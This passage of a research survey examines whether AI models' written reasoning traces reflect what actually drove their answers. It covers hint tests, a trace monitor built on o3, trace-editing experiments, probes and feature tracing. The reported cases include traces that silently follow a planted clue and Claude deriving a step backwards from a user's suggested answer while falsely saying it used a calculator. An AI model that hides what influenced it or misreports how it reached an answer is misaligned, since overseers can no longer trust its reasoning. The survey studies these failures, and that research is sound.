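The gap is partly due to length. A trace may run to thousands of tokens, while some answers were a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a source. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long text without referring to the clue. About 6.5% of the outputs hit a length limit, which may have cut off some answers before they mentioned the clue. So the 55.4% does not mean that models were hiding the clue in more than half of the cases. Still, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the clue.

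### Clues that take work to use

All of these tests used clues that a model can understand immediately. METR suspected that this was why so many traces didn't mention them, so it used 131 clues of varying difficulty.

METR tested each clue in 100 variations without allowing any reasoning steps. It called the clue trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and the trace necessary if the model was right at most 1% of the time. The three kinds of Anthropic clue that METR reused (professor, metadata and grading code) were trivial for all three models it tested: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

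Under METR's relaxed definition, a trace passes if it shows the working for a clue, even if it never mentions the clue. Models often failed this standard on trivial clues. But when clues were hard enough that a model's success rate without written steps was 70% or lower, more than 97% of its traces passed.

The 21,272 runs behind that last result amount to fewer independent tests. On average only about 55 of the clues required a trace, many of them came from similar templates, and METR reused each clue with about a hundred problems, six prompts and three models.

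In a more practical test, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the mathematics problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well on trivial clues, where many traces would have failed a hint test. If a trace contains only failed attempts at a problem and then gives a number, a reader can suspect a shortcut without knowing what it was.

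Detection may have been easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the two sets of runs differed in more than the presence of a clue. The model could not solve the problems used in the runs with clues, but it could solve those used in the runs without them. False alarms would also matter more where cheating is rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs used a clue, a detector with these error rates would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. METR considers the detector unsuitable for high-stakes uses.

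### Clues that work through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a low score on the hint test shows that readers cannot rule out an influence just because the trace doesn't mention it. The score does not show that the model ignored the steps it wrote, or that it omitted the clue in order to deceive anyone. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for B, and those arguments might then produce the answer B, even though the trace never mentions the professor.

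In their own hint tests, the researchers gave three small models from the Llama and Gemma families questions from three reasoning datasets. The hint was a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the traces that followed a hint did not mention it, and nearly all left it out when it was metadata or black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava then had each model answer every question 128 times. If the trace is an abridged account of the reasoning, they expected that some versions would include the clue. Say that $n$ of the runs follow the clue and $c$ of those mention it. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

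$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This reached nearly 90% for the Gemma model with the professor clue and 16 traces, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra traces hardly helped any of the three models when the clue was metadata or black squares. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model tested later, improved with each of the three clues, but most with the professor clue.

This figure can be high even when few individual traces mention the clue. If only 10 of 100 traces mention it, the formula gives an 84% chance that at least one of 16 will. The experiment shows that a model can produce a trace that mentions the professor, but a user normally reads only one trace, and in this example nine out of ten leave the professor out.

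Their second experiment bears more directly on whether a clue can act through steps that do not mention it. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the clued answer when the model has question $x$ and trace $c$ in front of it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the clue and the trace that the model wrote for it. The researchers compared

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

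They measured the direct effect by adding the clue but keeping the old trace. They measured the indirect effect by removing the clue and supplying the trace the model had written with the clue present. Suppose the probability of B is 10% at first, 40% with the clue and the old trace, and 35% with the new trace and no clue. The clue then has a direct effect of 30 percentage points and an indirect effect of 25.

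With the professor clue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The traces also made the other options less likely. So the written steps carried part of the clue's influence and did not merely justify an answer the model had already fixed.

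The kind of clue mattered here too. For metadata, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, while for the black squares more of the influence ran through the trace. Qwen-3-32B differed from the small models. With metadata, its indirect effect was negative on both datasets, so the trace it wrote after seeing the clue made the clued answer less likely.

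## Does the answer depend on the steps the model writes?

In a hint test, researchers change the question and check what the model writes about the change. They can also change the trace instead of the question and see whether the answer changes.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and researchers still use them. The team ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predates o1 and wrote out steps because the prompt told it to, usually in three to six sentences. They collected 100 traces for each question from eight multiple-choice tasks.

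One question is about the Huhulians, an invented people. Among them, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians have at least four? The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%.

### Four ways to change a trace

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace short, keeping only its first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model answer from what was left. They also removed the trace entirely. If the model picks 7.2% without any steps, it didn't need them and may have written them to fit an answer it already had, which the team calls post-hoc reasoning. If it picks 7.2% only once the multiplication is in the text, the steps affected its answer.

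To insert a mistake, the researchers had another model write a wrong version of one sentence, then had the original model continue from there. In the TV example, 24% became 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and settled on 4.67%, so its answer had followed the bad step. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the wrong sentence or may have noticed the error and worked around it.

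Rewording the trace tests whether its phrasing contains hidden information, for instance in word choice or punctuation. A model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy should have dropped if the original wording had carried hidden information, but it stayed about the same on almost every task.

Finally, the team replaced the whole trace with a string of dots to test whether the extra passes through the network helped on their own. Accuracy did not rise, however long the string was, and it fell slightly on two tasks. Wei and colleagues had found much the same with their rows of dots. Zaman and Srivastava used their three dots to measure whether the model's answer depends on the words, rather than whether the model can calculate without them.

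Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests in a score that is 0 if the answer never changes and gets closer to 1 the more often it does:

| Task | Cutting | Mistakes | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
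| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written steps changed the final answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. The model already got 96% of the easier science questions right without any steps, so it rarely needed them.

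Answers can depend on the steps without being any more accurate. The model's answers depended on its steps more on the logic questions than on any other task except algebra, yet its accuracy on those questions rose by only one percentage point. The steps must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### Stronger models rely on the steps less

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than the model with 175 billion. On addition problems, too, models gave the same answer with and without written steps more often when they were larger or had fewer numbers to add. On the eight tasks, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing steps, probably because they could not yet use them.

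The paper concludes from this that people who need a faithful explanation may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy questions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same four tests across languages and reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer resources. That would make sense if models rely more on written steps in the languages they handle less well.

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) ran the simplest version of the cutting test on four newer models, using 100 GSM8K problems. Each model answered every problem twice, once with steps and once with only a number. The two answers differed on 54% of problems for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

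These figures are doubtful. When Mehta collected five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose from 27% to 89%. The test compares each trace's answer with a direct answer, so the number of traces should have little effect on the average. The increase is too large to be chance and probably reflects a fault in the measurement. Mehta also notes that asking for only a number may do more than remove the steps; it may also change how the model handles the problem.

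### The effect of a single step

Editing a trace gives the model text it might never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by leaving the trace unchanged and rerunning the model from different points in it.

Let $s$ be the question together with the steps written so far, and let $a$ be the next step. $V(s)$ is the chance that the model, continuing from $s$, reaches the same final answer as the original trace. $Q(s,a)$ is that chance once step $a$ is in the text. The advantage of the step is the difference:

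$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

DeepSeek's training method assigns one advantage value to each whole attempt, while Du and colleagues calculate one for every step. They estimate these values by having the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace.

In a trace for a competition geometry problem, step 220 wonders whether there is an error in the problem setup. Step 305 suggests that the error is "in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both read like ordinary self-checks. Step 220 had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. At step 305, the model uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. That corresponds to 26 of 50 reruns before the step and 47 of 50 after it:

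$$A = \frac{47}{50} - \frac{26}{50} = 0.42$$

Fifty reruns are enough to detect a change that large, but the team calculated that a single before-and-after comparison may miss changes smaller than about 28 percentage points. To detect smaller changes, they pooled the reruns from neighbouring steps where the chance stayed level. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have moved the chance by more than 10 points. As a check, they split the reruns in half. Of the steps that were consequential in one half, 97% to 99% were also consequential in the other.

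The method is weaker when confidence builds gradually. In simulations where confidence rose steadily over five steps, the method attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. The team estimates that few real traces show this gradual rise, though it is more common with thinking on.

The researchers tested small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. To limit computation, they tested only the smallest with thinking turned on and left out traces of more than 600 steps.

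Consequential steps were rare. For the smallest model, they were about 2% of steps with thinking off and about 0.5% with thinking on. With thinking off, responses to the difficult AIME problems nearly always contained at least one, while many responses to easy problems contained none. In correct responses, steps that expressed doubt or reconsidered something were among the most likely to be consequential. In incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely to be consequential, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end instead of reaching it through the earlier steps.

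With thinking on, 61% of responses were likely to be right from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking works mainly because it leaves more problems "effectively solved before the response begins".

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. In every rerun from the first step, the model still writes the rest of the trace. A high chance of success at that point means the model will probably reach the right answer, but it may still need the remaining steps to get there. Similarly, a student who never gets long division wrong is almost certain to solve the next problem, but still needs to write out the working. Leaving out the longest traces may also have removed some of the hardest problems and raised the 61%.

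Du and colleagues discuss a similar case. Suppose a model is working out a long logical expression and gets it right on every rerun. The step that evaluates one part of the expression has an advantage of zero, because the model was going to succeed anyway. But if the model had written something different at that step, it might have got the answer wrong. Advantage identifies the steps where the model's chance of success changes, so it can miss steps that are necessary for the answer.

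The team also used the measure in a hint test. They took 100 stories in which people ask whether they were in the wrong and online readers had mostly said yes. They then added a remark that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. With the remark, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In the remaining traces, even steps that mentioned the expert were not consequential. A trace can therefore mention a hint, and so pass a hint test, when the answer was already almost certain.

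### Can a reader pick out the decisive steps?

Researchers often use a language model to pick out the steps that matter in a trace. Du and colleagues tested how well this works by giving four Qwen models the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step from it, and having them estimate that step's advantage.

They scored each judge on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the others. Guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measured advantages are noisy. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the main datasets and 0.080 on problems from a separate dataset.

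Training the judges on steps with known advantages helped mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those traces in the main datasets, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right answer. The team also looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained judge rated most important. For the better judges, 55–60% of these steps were consequential in traces with wrong answers, but only 8–16% were in traces with right answers.

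Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. The judges did worst on traces in which a model reaches a correct solution, which are the ones people would most like to trust. They could seldom tell whether a "wait" or an "aha" marked the moment of discovery or changed nothing.

The readers in this experiment were language models with at most 32 billion parameters. People or stronger models might do better, though making the trained judges larger helped little.

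### Training on traces from other problems

If the steps help a model because of their meaning, then training it on steps unrelated to the problem should make it perform worse. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

They took the correct traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm for finding the shortest path. A\* keeps a list of cells that it could explore next and always picks the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

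$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number left to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to the list or explores, along with both numbers. A program can check every line of such a trace, which nobody can do reliably for pages of English.

The team trained small models from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the mazes and their solutions, and some also saw the correct A\* traces. Others saw swapped traces, where each maze had its correct solution but the search record from a different maze. The team also compared correct and swapped traces on a second type of maze, which could contain loops.

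| Training mazes | Traces in training | Similar mazes solved | Cave-like mazes solved | Valid traces among solved similar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did better than the models trained on correct traces in every pair shown here. On similar mazes without loops, both kinds of model did far better than the model trained without traces.

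Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes found a path after an invalid search. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, the team tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any it had seen in training. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group of mazes, and only about half of those solutions came after a valid trace.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more valid either. It raised the share of mazes solved by the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1% on similar mazes, but the share of that model's solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model that had learned from mazes without loops, the share with a valid trace stayed near 98%.

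The length of a trace was also an unreliable sign of how hard a problem was. On mazes like those in its training data, one model wrote longer traces when A\* needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on mazes with loops. When the team removed the maze and left only a start and a goal in open space, the model solved 5 of 100 cases and often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

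Nobody has fully explained why swapped traces help. When the team swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share approached 100%. Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, suggest that the model may benefit from any consistent pattern in its training data, even a meaningless one. The model might also learn to do hidden computation while it writes the trace. Dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, but that model had not been trained to use them.

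The results show that a trace can improve answers without being a coherent account of the solution. The models trained on correct traces may still have used theirs, because comparing two separately trained models can't show whether either one uses what it writes. An invalid trace could also hold some useful information about the maze, since one illegal move invalidates the whole trace.

Mazes are also very different from English prose, where models may tend to use words in their ordinary sense. But Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, on the same mazes.

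### Matching the answer and causing it

A trace can agree perfectly with an answer that it did nothing to produce. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, isolated this problem with very small transformers that learned to complete chains such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

The arithmetic works like a clock with 97 hours, so 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. The model is given the first expression and writes the other two.

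The chain is consistent, because every step is correct and leads to the answer. But the model could have found 96 either by using the 18 − 19 it had just written or by going back to 2 × 9 − 19 and calculating from there. It would write the same chain either way, so nobody could tell which it did by reading the chain.

To tell them apart, the researchers replaced the first number in the written step with a random one. If 18 becomes 30, for example, a model that uses the step will calculate 30 − 19 and answer 11, while a model that skips it will still answer 96.

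When the training data contained no errors, the models could have predicted the answers perfectly from either the question or the written step, yet they learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favours simpler rules, and getting the answer from the written step takes one operation instead of two. In support of this, models relied on the written step more firmly when the researchers used questions that required three operations.

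Errors in the training data could reverse the preference. The researchers replaced numbers at random in some of the written steps. The models continued to use the steps when errors were below a certain level, but above it they increasingly worked from the question and ignored what they had written.

The researchers trained one model on data in which they had corrupted 1% of the questions and 10% of the written steps. Early in training, the model followed the written step. Later it became unsure whenever the step and the question disagreed, and by the end it relied on the question alone. The researchers infer that long training on imperfect worked solutions could make real models less faithful. This is still only a hypothesis about large models, because the transformers they tested had three layers, wrote a single intermediate step and were not trained with reinforcement learning.

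### Why dependence is not enough

The written steps are the reasoning that led to the answer only if the answer depends on them. If the model would have answered 96 whatever the written step contained, then 18 − 19 → 96 doesn't explain how it got 96.

A trace could still accurately report the model's reasoning even if the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, as nostalgebraist's post argues for easy questions. Lanham and colleagues also accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. Confirming that such a trace is accurate would require examining the model's internal state.

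A trace can also be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem by writing that a school has 48 pupils, 15 go home, and the other 33 form 3 groups of 11. If an experimenter changes the 33 to 30, the model answers 10. If the experimenter deletes the sentences or replaces them with dots, the model can no longer find the answer. If the experimenter rewords them but keeps the numbers, it still answers 11. The trace passes all four tests, but a reader who trusted it would think the model had been counting children, when the problem was about pencils.

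## What do the model's internal states show that the text leaves out?

Hint tests and edited traces use only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. With access to the network itself, researchers can also record its internal states, which are unlabelled numbers. To interpret them, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one particular fact from the states. They can also trace features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and work out which features influence which others.

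### Reading the answer before the model writes it

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many questions, save its internal states and label each state with the fact they want to read from it. They then train the probe, a classifier, to predict the label from the numbers in the state, and test it on new questions. If a probe could predict 11 from the states in the pencil problem before the model had written 48 or 33, those states would already contain information about the answer.

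Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes this way on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They took easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and harder ones from GPQA Diamond. Every question had four options, and the probe had to predict which one the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct.

A simple probe that looks at the state for one token did badly, with an accuracy of 32% for R1 on MMLU. The team reached 88% with a probe that combines the states for all the tokens so far. If $h_1,\dots,h_t$ are those states at one layer, the probe computes

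$$\bar h = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i h_i$$

and predicts the answer from $\bar h$. It learns how to set the weights $w_i$, so a few informative tokens can count for more than the rest. When the team trained the same kind of probe on random labels, it scored 28%, about the level of guessing. This suggests that the successful probe read information from the network and did not solve the questions by itself.

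The researchers compared the probe with two other ways to predict the answer partway through a trace. In one, they cut the trace off and made the model choose immediately, as Lanham and colleagues had done. In the other, they gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to identify which option, if any, the first model had committed to in the text.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini, reading the text, could name the answer only much later. On GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The gap is how much faster Gemini improved than the probe over the trace, and it is near zero when the text and the internal states become more informative at about the same rate. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast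 between easy and hard questions was weaker.

In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1 (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. For GPT-OSS, this was true of 124 of 514 traces (24%). On one question, about the term "New World Order", the probe was above 90% for option B before R1's trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

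Boppana and colleagues call such traces performative, but there is a simpler explanation than a show for an audience. Training of the kind used for R1 mainly rewards right answers, so it does little to make a model stop early or state its answer as soon as the answer is available.

There is some evidence here that a predictable answer often doesn't depend on the rest of the trace, although Du and colleagues' measurements of each step's advantage showed that it may. Taking the probe's prediction as soon as its confidence reached 95% kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the text came after the probe could predict the answer.

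### Does "aha" match a change inside?

Kambhampati and colleagues deny that an "aha" in a trace reflects a comparable event in the model. The probes can partly test this. In one R1 trace about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%. At step 38 the model brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the trace and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

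Across all of R1's MMLU traces, such turning points made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts, which is too strong, because they still occurred about half as often when the probe was confident throughout.

The timing of written reconsiderations was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to write one in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times. The team found no such pattern for R1 on GPQA, and GPT-OSS tended to write its reconsiderations before the jump. The results changed with the number of steps the team counted. Doubt in a trace is therefore some evidence that the model's answer was unsettled, but a particular "wait" does not necessarily mark the moment when the answer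 changed.

### Present but not necessarily used

A probe shows that information is present in the network's internal states, but the network may not use it. While a model works on the pencil problem, a probe could probably detect that the story involves a school, which has no bearing on the sum. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

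*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal states of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released before the company's first hybrid reasoning model. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features, that approximately reproduces the original's internal numbers. Only a few features are active at a time, and the researchers named each one by reading the texts that activate it most. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and drew a diagram of the main connections.

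One prompt was the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model wrote "Sacramento", so it had been using Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down.

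The diagram also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they examined involved several routes in parallel. This supports the premise, which Barez and colleagues considered likely but not yet established, that a single sequence of written steps can't describe everything the network does.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

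The team found two such routes when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a single pass. One estimates the sum. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other route handles only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the answer the model gives.

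The researchers then had the model explain briefly how it got 95. It described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The features behind the answer were the same as before, and the diagram showed no sign of carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. (People, too, can give sincere but wrong accounts of how they reached a result.)

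The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, so it was evidently using the feature to calculate the year.

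There is independent evidence that language models add in their own way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. This method differs from the two routes in Claude, but neither resembles carrying a 1.

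The addition example is good evidence against trusting explanations a model gives after its answer. It is weaker evidence about traces, because Claude had already written 95 when it described the carrying. If Claude had written the column-by-column steps first, later passes could have used them, as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpads.

### Steps worked backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also examined steps that came before the answer. In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't reliably calculate that cosine in its head. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is really about 0.755.)

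According to the diagram, the 0.8 did not come from any calculation of a cosine. The features for the user's 4 combined with features for dividing by 5, so the model had started from the suggested answer and derived the step that would lead to it:

$$4 \div 5 = 0.8 \quad\text{inside the network}, \qquad 0.8 \times 5 = 4 \quad\text{in the text}$$

When the researchers tested this in the original model, suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made it less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64 and reached the right answer regardless of the suggested answer.

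This goes further than a hint test, which can show only that the trace left out a clue. Here the trace presents 0.8 as an input to the calculation, but the network had derived it from the result. Zaman and Srivastava's defence, that such a trace may just be incomplete, doesn't work because the trace reverses the order in which the model reached the two numbers.

When the prompt contained no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The team found no sign of a real calculation, but their method may have missed one.

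That caveat applies to feature tracing in general. The diagrams gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The diagrams describe the substitute network, which can contain chains of influence that do not exist in the original. They also leave out how the model directs its attention, so nobody could tell why Claude had picked up the user's 4. A reasoning model's trace can run to thousands of words, and Anthropic says a researcher needs a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen.

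### States that the model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduced a quicker way to interpret internal states, the Jacobian lens, which translates a state partway through the network into words. As Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, it relies on a basic idea from calculus. Change one number in a middle layer slightly, and see how much each number in the last layer moves, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. The lens uses its average over many texts and positions:

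$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{last}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{words} = \text{output stage}\,(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, and the output stage is the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's state into token probabilities. Older lenses mostly estimate the next token. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens shows which words a state makes the model more likely to produce.

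The lens also lets researchers test whether the network uses what they find. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) summarises the original experiments. Each word has a direction in the internal states, and researchers can add that direction, remove it or swap it for another word's. The translations made sense and the edits strongly affected the output in a band of middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared this band to a global workspace, which in theories of the human mind is a shared store that many mental processes can draw on. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on that comparison.

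A word that shows up through the lens is better evidence of what influences the output than a successful probe, but a missing word proves little. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. They show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

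The factor $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across tokens ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). For example, a direction might push the model strongly towards "yes" in ordinary text, and just as strongly towards "no" after an instruction to reverse every answer. If both contexts are equally common, the effects cancel, so $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens shows nothing.

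The lens may also miss ideas that take a phrase to express, because it translates states into single tokens. The patterns it picks out account for only a small portion of the variation in the internal states, although they can still have a large effect.

### A detector for unfaithful traces

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the lens to build VERITAS, a detector that classifies traces as faithful or unfaithful (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). They gave each question and its trace to a small model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the model's internal states as it read.

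They divided each trace into fifths. For questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, they subtracted the states for one from the states for the other, at each layer and in each fifth, and used the lens to find words that matched the difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful traces. For a new trace, VERITAS measures how well the states match these words, at which layers, and how the match changes over the trace. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to classify the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

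The team tested VERITAS on 2,320 traces from two collections. BonaFide is a single set of traces that followed a misleading hint, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. FaithCoT-Bench provided the other four sets, whose traces expert annotators labelled.

Because 87.5% of the BonaFide traces are unfaithful, a detector could get 87.5% right there by calling every trace unfaithful. The team therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful traces and the share of unfaithful traces that a method classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The results with Qwen3 were:

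| Set | Traces | Unfaithful | VERITAS | Best other method on this set | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | 88% | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.581 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 354 | 23% | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.673 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 400 | 32% | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.606 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 389 | 28% | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.571 |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 161 | 40% | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.444 |

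VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama. The best competitor with Qwen3, which tracks the probability of the answer along the trace, averaged 0.655. The best competitor with Llama, a probe on the last token of the trace, averaged 0.644. VERITAS has a smaller lead over the best competitor on each set, averaging about four points with Qwen3. With Qwen3, a plain probe ranked the BonaFide traces slightly better than VERITAS did.

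The judges that read only the text did poorly, but they were models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran with reasoning turned off, so the comparison doesn't show how VERITAS would do against a strong judge.

A bigger problem is that VERITAS examines the internal states of Qwen3 or Llama as they read traces written mostly by other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The states therefore show how the reading model processes the text, not what led the original model to its answer. On BonaFide, a faithful trace mentions the hint and an unfaithful one doesn't, so the reading model's states would differ simply because the words do.

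The labels have a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are closed models, so outside annotators could not check the models' traces against the computation that produced them. VERITAS learned to reproduce the annotators' judgements, and its score measures agreement with those judgements.

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also score reasoning traces from internal states in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They say their score concerns "observable faithfulness", meaning that the reasoning is valid, rests on the evidence and agrees with the answer. They don't claim that it identifies what caused the answer.

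Before researchers can judge traces by a method that examines a model's internal states, they need to test the method on cases where they already know the cause. They would need to record the model's states while it writes the trace, and change those states to confirm what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the cosine problem, working with a few lines of text and a good idea of what they would find.

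## What can people learn from the reasoning they are shown?

Few users can record a network's internal states, so most have to judge a model by the text on their screen. At the end of 2026, that text is often not the model's reasoning trace.

### Traces, summaries and blanks

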